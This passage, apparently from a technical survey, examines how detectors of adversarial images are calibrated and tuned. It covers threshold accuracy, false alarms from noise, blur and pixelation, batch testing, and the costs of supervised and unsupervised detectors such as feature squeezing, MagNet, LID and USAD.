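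The best squeezer can't be identified from clean images alone, however. Xu and colleagues write that a lower threshold is always preferable because it makes the detector more sensitive, but their results show that this is a poor rule for choosing between squeezers. On CIFAR-10, the lowest threshold was 0.2770, for a version of non-local means that caught 48% of attacks, while the 2×2 median filter had a threshold four times as high and caught 84%. On MNIST, the squeezer with the lowest threshold caught the fewest attacks. A low threshold means only that a squeezer does little damage to clean images, and a squeezer that changed nothing would have a threshold of zero and catch no attacks.

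Combining the best squeezer of each type doesn't always produce the best detector. On ImageNet, rounding to 3 bits alone caught more attacks than rounding to 5 bits, but the best combination used 5 bits. A combination's score is the largest distance among its squeezers, so its threshold is at least as high as the highest of their individual thresholds. Including 3-bit rounding would have raised the threshold from 1.2128 to at least 1.4417, making the other squeezers less useful.

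The engineer therefore has to test combinations. Xu and colleagues tried three types of squeezer on photographs, and choosing one of each type gives 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 combinations. They tested several and kept the one with the best detection rate over all their attacks, so the configuration was not fully unsupervised. Making the attacked images would also have taken time, about 36 hours for the 1,100 CIFAR-10 images in their experiments at the speeds they report.

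### Choosing settings without attacks

The same difficulty arises with out-of-distribution detectors, which detect inputs unlike the training data. Designers usually tune them on a collection of unfamiliar images. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of collection can change which detector performs best.

Their alternative needs only the classifier's own training data.

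1. Remove a few classes at random and train a copy of the classifier on the rest.
2. Treat images from the missing classes as unfamiliar.
3. Repeat this with other random choices, and find the settings that work best on average.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with different numbers of missing classes, and use fresh samples to decide which number to keep.

This method requires computing time instead of outside data. With five random choices for each of three possible numbers of missing classes, the engineer would train 15 extra classifiers. The method beat simpler ones for detectors with many settings and roughly matched them for detectors with few.

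It might not work as well for attacks, because a missing class differs from the others in what its pictures show, whereas an attacked picture of a cat still looks like a cat. Mondal and colleagues also tried tuning on FGSM examples or on images of pure noise, and found that neither was consistently best. Each substitute also has its own setting, the size of the perturbation or the strength of the noise, which designers usually pick by hand.

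Some settings have little effect on detection. USAD, the batch detector, has a bandwidth that controls how quickly the similarity between two images falls with distance. A standard rule sets it from the median distance in the data. When Zhou and colleagues varied the bandwidth from a quarter of that value to four times it, the share of attacked batches that USAD caught changed by at most 0.8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points for SAMMD, the earlier batch detector. The test covered one dataset, one network and one attack, but the result is a clear exception to the complaint that unsupervised detectors need careful tuning.

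### How accurate is the threshold?

A threshold depends on which clean images happen to be in the calibration set. If the engineer aims for a false positive rate p and has n calibration images, the standard error of the resulting rate is about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Xu and colleagues had about 450 clean ImageNet images for calibration. With a target rate of 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 450) ≈ 0.0103, or about one percentage point, so the true rate would usually lie between 3% and 7%.

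On the other half of Xu and colleagues' clean images, the detector's false positive rate was 8.33%. Sampling error in both halves would typically make their rates differ by about 1.5 points. The actual gap was 3.3 points, which chance would produce only once or twice in a hundred attempts, and they don't explain it.

A larger calibration set solves most of this problem. When Aldahdooh and colleagues retested feature squeezing, they calibrated it on half of each dataset's test images, at least 5,000 images. The false positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.3% on all four datasets.

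The review's calibration missed its target for two other detectors. On three datasets, MagNet was calibrated on 5,000 images to flag 5% of clean images, but it flagged only 0.5% to 0.9%. The standard error is about 0.3 points, so sampling error can't explain the gap. A threshold this strict also misses attacks that the intended one would have caught, so the review probably understates how well MagNet detects them. On Tiny ImageNet, SFAD flagged too many clean images, 16.4% against a target of 10%.

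Low false-positive targets require many more calibration images. With MagNet's original 0.1% target on MNIST and 5,000 calibration images, the standard error is about 0.045 percentage points, nearly half the target.

Yun and colleagues use a rule that allows for the size of the calibration set. They sort the n clean scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

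where α is the target and the brackets mean rounding up. With 450 images and a target of 5%, k is 429, which leaves 21 scores above the threshold. If new clean images come from the same source, the chance of flagging one is then at most 22/451, or 4.9%, averaged over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Any particular set can still give a higher or lower rate.

The rule also shows when a calibration set is too small. For a target of 0.1% and 450 images, k is 451, but there are only 450 scores, so the engineer would need at least 999 images.

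Yun and colleagues divide their clean data into three parts. They use one to train the detector's small networks, one to put its two scores on a common scale, and one to set the threshold. The networks reconstruct their training images unusually well, so reusing those images for the other steps would produce low scores and too low a threshold, and new clean images would set off too many alarms. Separating the data makes the detector more reliable but increases the amount of clean data it needs.

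A carefully calibrated detector can still need supervision elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that handle both images and text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The detection score is the number of "attack-relevant" features an image activates. The threshold is set using clean images, with a target of 2%, but somebody has to decide beforehand which features are relevant to attacks.

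### How many alarms are real?

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the threshold is perfectly calibrated. Take one attack in 10,000 inputs, a 5% false positive rate, and the detection rate of about 85% that feature squeezing reached on photographs. The detector then raises 0.85 correct alarms on average for every 500 false ones:

0.85 / (0.85 + 500) ≈ 0.0017

Only about one in 590 alarms is real. With the 8.33% rate on ImageNet, it would be about one in 970.

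Half the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.0085% with no loss of detection. An engineer would need nearly 12,000 clean images before even one was likely to exceed the threshold that gives this rate.

In practice, a stricter threshold reduces detection. Xu and colleagues raised their detector's threshold on CIFAR-10 until the false positive rate was 1.28%, so that they could compare it with MagNet. The detection rate dropped from 85% to 62%. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the share of alarms that were real would rise from 0.17% to about 0.5%. The operator would lose more than a quarter of the detections and still face about 200 false alarms for every real one.

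All of this also applies to supervised detectors. A supervised detector with the same two rates would raise as many false alarms, and its designers would need as many clean images to measure a low false positive rate.

### Settings and costs of eight detectors

Aldahdooh and colleagues configured three supervised detectors (LID, KD+BU and NSS) and five unsupervised ones for their comparison. KD+BU combines the density of hidden activations with the classifier's uncertainty, which it measures by switching off random units and repeating the prediction. NSS uses 18 statistics that describe how natural an image looks. The table lists the settings that varied between datasets and the reviewers' rankings of training effort, extra storage and delay.

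| Detector | Learns from attacks | Settings that varied | Training | Storage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | yes | bandwidth of the density estimate | high | low | low |
| LID | yes | number of neighbours | high | low | low |
| NSS | yes | two settings of its classifier | medium | low | none |
| Feature squeezing | no | rounding, smoothing | low | none | medium |
| MagNet | no | target false positive rate | medium | medium | low |
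| DNR | no | layers | high | high | none |
| SFAD | no | layers, limits on abstaining | medium | high | none |
| NIC | no | none | high | high | high |

The supervised detectors needed adjusting too. KD+BU's bandwidth was 1.26 on MNIST, 1 on SVHN, and 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. LID used 20 neighbours on two datasets and 30 on the others. KD+BU failed completely on several attacks on Tiny ImageNet, which Aldahdooh and colleagues blame partly on an unsuitable bandwidth. They attribute tuning that doesn't carry over between datasets to unsupervised detectors, but KD+BU is supervised and has the same weakness.

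NIC, which checks activations within and between layers, kept the same settings on every dataset, but Aldahdooh and colleagues didn't optimise its one-class models or run the gray-box tests on it because it was too complex. They also left DNR out of the Tiny ImageNet tests because its classifiers would have been too demanding to train.

In these rankings, neither supervised nor unsupervised detectors consistently need fewer resources to train. Feature squeezing needs the least, while NIC and DNR are among those that need the most, alongside the supervised KD+BU and LID. The two kinds differ more clearly in storage. According to the review, storage is the main drawback of unsupervised detection, since most of these detectors keep extra models in memory. A supervised detector may need to store only the parameters of a small classifier.

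These ratings are the reviewers' judgements on a three-step scale, not measurements in seconds or megabytes. The reviewers also designed SFAD, one of the eight detectors.

The detectors' measured computing requirements at run time vary just as widely. On photographs, feature squeezing runs the classifier four times per image, once for the original and once for each of three squeezed copies. The median filter alone needs only two runs and caught 83.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.5% for the full combination. An operator short of computing power might reasonably drop the other two squeezers, although they helped more on ImageNet.

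The KL-based detector *KoALA* is much faster to run. It increased the time for a batch of 128 images from 0.27 to 0.32 seconds on a ResNet-18, and from 1.03 to 1.09 seconds on CLIP. But it works only after the designer has fine-tuned the classifier itself. Before fine-tuning, the ResNet-18 system handled only 5% of clean images correctly because of false alarms, and afterwards it handled 74% correctly.

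BEYOND, another detector that needs no attack examples, uses a separate network trained on unlabelled images to compare an image with altered copies of itself. Yun and colleagues report that this network has almost 12 times as many parameters as the classifier it protects. All eight detection methods they compared, including two of their own, needed some fitting or optimisation beyond training the classifier.

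### Making attacks for supervised detectors

A supervised detector needs adversarial examples, and the time it takes to make them depends on the attack. Xu and colleagues timed their attacks on CIFAR-10 in 2017, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The last column of the table scales their times to a training set of 10,000 examples.

| Attack | Seconds per image | Time for 10,000 images |
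|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 3 minutes |
| BIM | 0.2 | 33 minutes |
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 67 minutes |
| JSMA | 8–14 | 1–1.6 days |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 10–12 | 1.2–1.4 days |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 225 | 26 days |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 367–426 | 42–49 days |

Modern hardware is much faster, and attack software can process many images at once, so these times are now useful mainly for comparing attacks. The slowest attack takes about 20,000 times as long as the fastest. This gives designers a strong reason to train on FGSM, BIM or PGD and hope that the detector also works on the other attacks. NSS, for example, learns only from PGD examples.

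Aldahdooh and colleagues trained and tested KD+BU and LID on one attack at a time, which on CIFAR-10 meant 18 versions of each detector for the white-box attacks alone. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't match the detector to the attack in this way. The false positive rate also depended on the attack used for training, ranging from 0% to 25% for LID on CIFAR-10. The operator could control the rate by setting LID's threshold on clean images, as with an unsupervised detector, but that adds another configuration step.

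Supervised detectors may also need retraining to include each new attack, while unsupervised ones do not. New data affect both kinds. The review warns more generally against complex detectors that a company would have to retrain many times as new data or new attacks appear.

### When the results depend on one setting

AmI, short for "Attacks Meet Interpretability", is a detector for face recognition that Tao and colleagues introduced in 2018. It first finds neurons that respond to features a person would recognise, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. It then builds a second version of the network in which these neurons are stronger and the others weaker. If the two versions identify the face as different people, AmI flags the image. This procedure requires no attacked images.

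The strength of the adjustment depends on a setting called β. For a neuron with activation v, the new value is

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (βσ))) · v

where min is the lowest activation and σ is the standard deviation. For a neuron three standard deviations above the minimum, the default of β = 60 multiplies the activation by 1.20. With β = 8, the factor is 1.46.

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could not reproduce the published detection rates with the default value of β, and then looked for values that would. Some of the attacks in the table add a patch or glasses to the face. "First" and "next" refer to the identity the attacker targets.

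| Attack | Published rate | Rate at β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the published results came from adjusting β for each attack. Their evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it. If the detection rate rises steadily as β falls, some value of β will match almost any published figure, whether or not the original designers used it. Either way, an operator who doesn't know the attack can't choose the matching value.

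Using a low β for everything can make AmI flag many images that the classifier labels correctly, which the detection rate does not measure. In a test with Carlini and Wagner's attack, AmI with β = 5 caught all 1,320 images that had fooled the classifier, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) that the classifier still labelled correctly. At β = 60 it flagged only 10 of 4,251 such images. These were failed attacks rather than clean photographs, so 92% is not a false positive rate in the usual sense. Still, a detector that flagged nearly every image would produce much the same result. Ma and Ye criticise the original evaluation for testing only adversarial examples, which leaves false alarms uncounted.

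They also found that the results changed with the software. AmI caught two of three successful attacks on Windows with PyTorch, none of four on Linux with Caffe, and two of four on a Mac with PyTorch. These samples are far too small to rank the systems, and the Linux test differed from the others in both operating system and library. Part of the variation came from the classifier rather than AmI, because two of the attacked faces that fooled the classifier on Linux and on the Mac got the right label on Windows. A cautious engineer would recheck the threshold after any software change, which takes only a set of clean images and some computing time.

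### Moving a detector to a new classifier

Some detectors need to be reconfigured when the classifier is replaced. Feature squeezing needs a new threshold and perhaps new squeezers. Detectors that model hidden activations need refitting, because the new network's activations have a different meaning and often a different size. The CLIP-based detector of Krakover and colleagues doesn't use the classifier, so it can stay as it is. A supervised detector that uses hidden layers also needs refitting, usually on new examples made by attacking the new classifier.

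In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured how much of a supervised detector's performance remains after such a change. Their detector takes activations from four stages of the network, converts each set into a vector of 128 numbers, and computes how similar these vectors are to one another. A small network then uses the vectors and their similarities to decide whether the image is adversarial. They trained the detector on PGD examples and tested it with attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

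They compared three ways of moving the detector to a new classifier. The AUCs below are averages over three datasets, three pairs of networks and four attacks. In every row but the first, they are also averages over different amounts of training data.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Reuse the detector without retraining | 0.299 |
| Train a new detector from scratch | 0.840 |
| Adapt the old detector with GraphRectify | 0.877 |

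The reused detector did worse than guessing. It did worst between different types of network, with an AUC of 0.141 when moved from a ResNet-18 to a MobileNetV2. Some failure was inevitable there, because the vectors had to come from untrained conversion layers wherever the two networks' activations differed in size. But reuse also failed between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which are closely related and have activations of matching sizes.

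GraphRectify keeps the part of the detector that compares the vectors and trains only a new connection to the classifier. For each image, it runs both the old and the new network, and uses the old network's vector vₛ to correct the new one's vector vₜ:

corrected vector = vₜ + 0.1 · tanh(R(vₜ, vₛ))

R is a small trained network. Tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1, so no entry of the vector can move by more than 0.1. The drawback is that the operator has to keep the old classifier running while the detector is in use.

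Training a new detector from scratch can work nearly as well as adapting an existing one, and it requires less data than one might expect. With 1% of the training data, new detectors had a higher average AUC than adapted ones (0.789 against 0.764), but adaptation was better from 5% upwards. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained from scratch on 1% of the data, about 420 images, reached an AUC of 0.867. With all 42,000 available images it reached 0.888, although the training schedule was too short to use most of them. Retraining a supervised detector for a new classifier may therefore require few resources when the attacks take as little compute to generate as PGD.

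## Why does ordinary noise trigger these detectors?

A detector fitted on clean inputs measures how far a new input departs from them. Attacks can cause such a departure, but so can rain on a lens, dim light or heavy compression. The detection score usually doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a threshold that works for sharp photographs can flag a large share of grainy ones.

Small changes in the scores can greatly increase the false positive rate because the threshold lies in the tail of the clean distribution. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5%. If a noisier camera raises every score by 0.5, the rate becomes 12.6%, and if it raises them by 1, the rate becomes 26%. If noise instead increases the standard deviation to 1.5 without changing the mean, the rate becomes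 13.6%.

A shift in the scores raises the false positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A threshold of 3.09 gives a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a shift of one standard deviation raises that to 1.8%, which is 18 false alarms per thousand images instead of one.

Yun and colleagues use a calibration rule that accounts for the size of the calibration set, but ordinary noise can still trigger the detector. The rule's guarantee holds only if new clean images are statistically interchangeable with the calibration images, and they state that it fails when the data shift.

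### How noise raises the score

Feature squeezing compares a classifier's predictions before and after a filter removes detail from the image. On a grainy image, the filter also removes the grain, so the classifier receives two different pictures and its prediction can change without any attack. Using several filters, or squeezers, and taking the largest distance between predictions makes false alarms more common. Suppose each of three squeezers pushes 2% of sharp images over the threshold, so the detector flags at most 6%. If grain raises the median filter's share to 20%, the detector flags at least 20%, regardless of the other two. Averaging the distances would reduce this effect, but it would also hide an attack that only one squeezer can undo.

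Reconstruction error can rise even when the noise hardly affects the classifier. In the earlier example, the photograph has a reconstruction error of 1.0 and the detector has a threshold of 1.5. If the autoencoder removes random noise completely, the error becomes √(1.0² + n²), where n is the noise's L2 norm. The error reaches 1.5 when n is about 1.12. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a standard deviation of only 0.02, or five brightness levels.

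The detector flags the harmless noisy image but not the attack in that example, which has an L2 size of 0.3 and is far more dangerous. All of the attack's change is in the one direction that misleads the classifier, whereas the noise is spread over 3,072 directions and typically moves the image only 0.02 in that one. The autoencoder's error doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every direction equally.

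Noise lowers an image's likelihood because a generative model can't predict random grain. Blur tends to raise it, since smooth images are easier to predict. A test that rejects only low likelihoods would therefore pass most blurred images, while one that also rejects unusually high likelihoods could flag them. In detectors that use hidden layers, noise moves the activations at each layer away from those of clean examples. Scores based on KL divergence can jump when a very small probability changes.

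Noise and attacks may be hard to separate because the mistakes they cause are fundamentally related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue from theory and experiments that mistakes on attacked images and on randomly corrupted ones are two forms of the same phenomenon. If so, a signal that the classifier is close to a mistake will often appear for both kinds of image. They recommend testing defences on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with ordinary corruptions.

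### What the corruption tests found

ImageNet-C and its smaller counterpart CIFAR-10-C apply 15 main kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include sensor noise, blur, snow, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Tests of attack detectors seldom cover the whole set.

Yun and colleagues tested a detector trained only on clean images. Its combined score measures whether a network's layers are consistent with one another and whether the network's prediction is stable. They set the threshold to give 5% false positives on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and applied it to non-adversarial images with five kinds of change. They then set a new threshold for each kind, using other images with the same change.

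| Change to the image | False positives, original threshold | False positives, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

In the bell-curve model, the Gaussian noise result corresponds to a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations and the pixelation result to about 2.4. Yun and colleagues describe the brightness and contrast changes as mild and the noise and pixelation as severe, so the table doesn't rank the five changes by how much trouble they cause. The table does show that a clean-only detector can be unaffected by some visible changes and fail badly on others.

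A separate test added random noise of three sizes to images and kept only those whose predicted label stayed the same. The false positive rate remained just below 5% with noise of 4 or 8 brightness levels but rose to 17.5% at 32 levels. A stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of clean images, flagged 12.4% of the images with the strongest noise.

These figures are consistent with noise that pushes about one image in eight far into the tail and leaves the rest almost unchanged. That would raise the 1% rate to about 13% and the 5% rate to about 17%, close to the measured rates. A simple shift of all the scores fits less well, because a shift large enough to turn 5% into 17.5% would turn 1% into only about 5%. If the noise does affect only some images, raising the threshold slightly would remove few of the false alarms, since those images have scores well above it.

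Other detectors have done better with noise. *Feature-Filter* (2021), whose detector filters out an image's less prominent features, reports a test on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, Poisson noise (the grain typical of dim light) and isolated black and white pixels. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, the detector accepted close to 95% of the images with Poisson noise, and its results for the other two types of noise were similar. This test also used only noise that left the prediction unchanged.

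The prime-rounding detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* reached an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUC of 0.99 in a test with Gaussian noise from the CIFAR corruption set. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector's precision of 0.97 and detection rate of 0.96 imply that it flagged about 3% of the noisy clean images. The paper concludes that the detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks, but it reports results for only one of the 15 kinds of corruption it lists, so it gives no evidence about blur, compression or pixelation.

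JPEG compression can be harder to distinguish from an attack than noise is. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) examines a detector for attacks on systems that recognise faked faces. The detector purifies each image, which is meant to remove adversarial changes, and combines 24 resulting measurements into a signature. The table shows the cosine similarity between the signatures of ordinary changes and that of an attack. A similarity of 1 means that two signatures point in the same direction.

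| Ordinary change | Similarity to the attack's signature |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 50, 70 or 80 | above 0.92 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Poisson noise | 0.64 |

The weaker Gaussian noise resembled the attack more than the stronger noise did. The similarity with JPEG compression is probably due in part to the attacker having optimised the changes to survive compression at quality 80. The detector is supervised, but training its final classifier on both attacked and unattacked images did not prevent the confusion, and the paper later used a different signal.

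### Images that the classifier gets wrong

Several detectors score an image partly by how uncertain or unstable the classifier's prediction is, so clean images that are hard for the classifier also tend to score high. This happened with Miller and colleagues' detector.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the results of Yun and colleagues. Their classifier labelled 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, 88.7% of clean images were both correctly labelled and not flagged. Correctly labelled images that were flagged therefore made up 3.8% of all clean images, and mislabelled images that were flagged made up the other 1.2%. This means the detector flagged about 16% of the mislabelled images, compared with 4% of the correctly labelled ones.

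Noise can therefore cause false alarms indirectly, by making the classifier mislabel more images. If noise raised the share of mislabelled images from 7.5% to 30%, and the detector still flagged 16% of mislabelled images and 4% of correctly labelled ones, the false positive rate would rise from 5% to nearly 8%. Even if the classifier mislabelled every image, the rate would be only 16%. The rates of 35% for Gaussian noise and 79% for pixelation must therefore come mostly from a direct effect on the detector's scores.

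Tests that keep only images whose label is unchanged leave out this indirect effect. This makes sense for checking that harmless noise raises no alarm. But a camera in the rain produces some images whose label changes and some whose label doesn't, so an estimate of the number of false alarms should include both.

An alarm on a mislabelled image has some value if a person reviews the image and can correct the label, even though nobody attacked the system. The cause matters more if each alarm blocks a user or starts a security investigation. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) treats these uses together. It tests a score that, like feature squeezing, is based on whether predictions stay the same under a set of transformations. The tests cover 19 corruptions, PGD attacks and unfamiliar images.

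### When the data change over time

A detector with the same settings can start to raise more false alarms when a lens gets dirty, a phone maker changes its image processing, or the seasons change. For text, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated instructions may give a very different false positive rate on real chatbot conversations.

Some researchers deliberately use the same kinds of score to detect ordinary changes. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), the image experiment uses the entropy of a classifier's predictions, calibrating on at most 50 clean CIFAR-10 images before monitoring a stream of 5,000 corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's early KL test for attacks relies on the same quantity. A rise in entropy alone is not enough to distinguish an attack from ordinary corruption such as fog.

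This makes automatic recalibration risky. Suppose an engineer resets the threshold every week so that it flags the highest 1% of recent scores. If 5% of the week's inputs were attacks and they had the highest scores, the new threshold would catch only one attack in five. Somebody has to check that the recent inputs contain no attacks before using them for calibration, which takes time whenever conditions change.

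### Training on noisy images labelled as clean

A supervised detector can learn that random noise is harmless if its training data include examples of it. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe how two detectors in their review, KD+BU and LID, do this.

1. Attack a set of clean images.
2. Make noisy copies of the same clean images, with random noise scaled to the size of the attack's changes. For an L0 attack, alter the same number of pixels at random.
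3. Compute the detector's measurements for all three groups.
4. Train a simple classifier to separate the attacked images from the other two groups, with the noisy copies labelled as clean.

Matching the size of the noise to the size of the attack matters because, if the attacked images had larger changes than the noisy ones, the classifier could learn to separate them by size and would then mistake stronger noise for an attack. When the sizes are equal, it has to use other differences between adversarial and random changes.

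But this trains the detector only on noise of that kind and size. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack makes very small changes, so a detector trained on it learns from very faint noise. The procedure doesn't train the detector on blur or compression either.

The two detectors still raised many false alarms in the review. On the SVHN house numbers, KD+BU had a false positive rate of up to 17%, depending on the attack used for training. LID reached 34% on Tiny ImageNet with a PGD attack under the L1 norm. These rates come from ordinary test images, so they don't directly measure tolerance to added noise, but they show that training on noisy examples doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate.

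NSS, the third supervised detector, was trained on clean images and PGD examples, with no noisy copies. Its false positive rate was 0% on MNIST, 0.5% on SVHN, 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 21.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the Tiny ImageNet rate to the many noisy images in the training data, though they did not test this by removing those images. They suggest adding noisy examples labelled as clean, as is done for KD+BU and LID.

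On Tiny ImageNet, NSS flagged 20% to 21% of the images from several mild PGD attacks, slightly below its rate for clean images, so its alarms were no help in detecting those attacks.

Feature squeezing stayed close to its 5% false positive target on the same dataset, probably because its threshold was set on other Tiny ImageNet images with similar noise. Noise already in the calibration set doesn't raise the false positive rate above its target, although it may push the threshold so high that the detector misses attacks. The rate exceeds the target when new images are noisier than the calibration images, or noisy in a different way.

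Results on ImageNet also suggest that supervised detectors may share this problem. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite false positive rates of about 14.5% for the supervised detector LID and 14.6% for the unsupervised detector NIC. They attribute LID's difficulties on ImageNet partly to noise in the images.

Designers of unsupervised detectors can use noisy examples too, since adding noise to a clean image requires no attack. In one MNIST experiment, Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training and test images. They gave the noise the same mean and variance as the changes made by FGSM, so the setting still depended on knowledge of an attack. An engineer could instead choose the noise level from the camera's specifications. Testing for false alarms on noisy images is equally simple, and *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the false positive rate on random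 noise as its primary measure.

### Calibrating on noisy images

The simplest remedy is to include noisy clean images in the calibration set, which raises the threshold, but more attacks then fall below it. Suppose the mean score is 0 for sharp clean images, 1 for noisy clean images and 3 for attacked sharp images, with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. The table shows the effect of different thresholds when the target is 5% false positives.

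| Calibration images | Threshold | Sharp clean images flagged | Noisy clean images flagged | Attacks on sharp images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp only | 1.645 | 5% | 26% | 91% |
| Half sharp, half noisy | 2.34 | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| Noisy only | 2.645 | 0.4% | 5% | 64% |
| Separate threshold for each | 1.645 and 2.645 | 5% | 5% | 91% |

With the mixed calibration set, the false alarm rate meets the 5% target on average, but it is above 5% for noisy images and below 5% for clean ones. The false alarms could therefore fall mainly on users with the cheapest cameras.

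Yun and colleagues measured a similar trade-off over 12 combinations of dataset and network, using the FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Their simplified score requires the original of each altered image, so it can't be deployed as a detector, but it shows how the choice of calibration images affects the result.

| Calibration images | Cropped images flagged | Mirrored images flagged | Noisy images flagged | Attacks caught |
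|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped only | 5.0% | 26.6% | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Mirrored only | 23.7% | 5.0% | 23.3% | 97.8% |
| Noisy only | 65.6% | 54.3% | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| All three | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 88.4% |

Calibrating on cropped, mirrored and noisy images together brought every false positive rate close to the target, with far fewer false alarms on mirrored and noisy images than calibrating on cropped images alone. However, it also raised the share of missed attacks from 3.9% to 11.6%.

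Calibrating on noise alone gave the worst results on both counts. A detector calibrated this way can flag even milder changes, such as cropping and mirroring. This is because the calibration images also determine which score values are normal, and unusually low values count as suspicious along with high ones.

### Separate thresholds for different conditions

In the simple model, separate thresholds avoid the compromise. In the corruption test, they brought all five false positive rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, but Yun and colleagues did not report how many attacks the detector caught at those thresholds. For pixelated images, the new threshold must be higher than the scores of about 94% of the clean images that the old one wrongly flagged, so the detector could miss many more attacks.

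The operator also has to know which threshold applies. A system can estimate JPEG quality from the file, and a fixed camera can switch thresholds at dusk, but fog and dirty lenses are harder to recognise reliably. Each condition also needs its own calibration images.

An attacker may be able to choose the condition by adding noise to an attacked image. In the simple model, an attacked image with an average score of 3 that was treated as noisy would face a threshold of 2.645 instead of 1.645, and the detector would catch 64% of such images instead of 91%. Adding noise doesn't help the attacker if it raises the attacked image's score as much as it raises a clean image's. Whether it does depends on the detector, and an engineer can find out only by testing attacked images under each condition.

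### Averaging over a batch

Testing a batch of inputs together reduces the effect of random differences between images, because one grainy photograph among 50 hardly changes the average score. It doesn't help when the whole batch is noisier than the calibration set, and can even increase false alarms. In the bell-curve model, a single score has a standard deviation of 1, and the average of 50 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.14. If noise raises every image's score by 0.5, a single-image detector raises a false alarm for 12.6% of clean images, while a test based on the batch average does so for 97% of clean batches.

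Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can trigger USAD, their batch detector, as well as attacks, because it checks whether two sets of images have the same distribution. They measured this effect with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. With a target of 5%, the statistic based on noise response flagged 7.8% of clean batches and the one based on variance flagged 9.8%. The change of dataset seems to have had only a small effect on either statistic. The experiment did not include blur, compression or sensor noise.

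They then raised the thresholds until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches triggered an alarm. The two statistics still caught 99.6% and 99.9% of PGD batches with a budget of 4 brightness levels. Of the remedies in these experiments, this one reduced detection the least, but every image in the attacked batches had been attacked. A batch with only a few attacked images would produce a weaker signal, which might not reach the higher threshold.

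Even at the usual threshold, attacks are hard to detect when only a small share of the images in a batch are adversarial. With a PGD budget of 8 brightness levels, USAD detected 65% of 50-image batches when 10% of the images were attacked, but only 15% when 5% were. Increasing the batch size to 1,000 images raised these detection rates to 96% and 40%.

Larger batches improve detection only up to a point, because the size of the clean reference set also limits the accuracy of the comparison. Zhou and colleagues express the effective sample size as nm / (n + m), where n is the number of reference images and m the number in the batch. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 images raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and no batch can raise it above 100. If the share of attacked images halves, keeping the same detection rate takes about four times the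 effective sample size, so an operator who expects rare attacks needs a larger reference set as well as larger batches.

### Asking for confirmation

A detector can also require a second positive test before it raises an alarm. Wan and Yang's supervised detector does this. It combines the scores of three trained components, then uses a separate classifier to reject alarms that look false. This second step can only remove alarms, so it can't raise the detection rate and may lower it. It helps most when noise affects the two tests differently. If the same noise raises both scores, the second test will confirm many of the false alarms.

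## Do supervised detectors perform better?

It isn't clear that supervised detectors perform better, although training a detector on an attack should help it recognise that attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues say that supervised detectors generally do better, but the results of their own comparison don't clearly support this. In newer tests, supervised detectors rank at both the top and the bottom.

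### Three detectors that learn from attacks

KD+BU, by Feinman and colleagues, combines two measurements. The kernel density (KD) shows how close an image's hidden activations z lie to those of the n training images in the predicted class:

KD(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / σ²)

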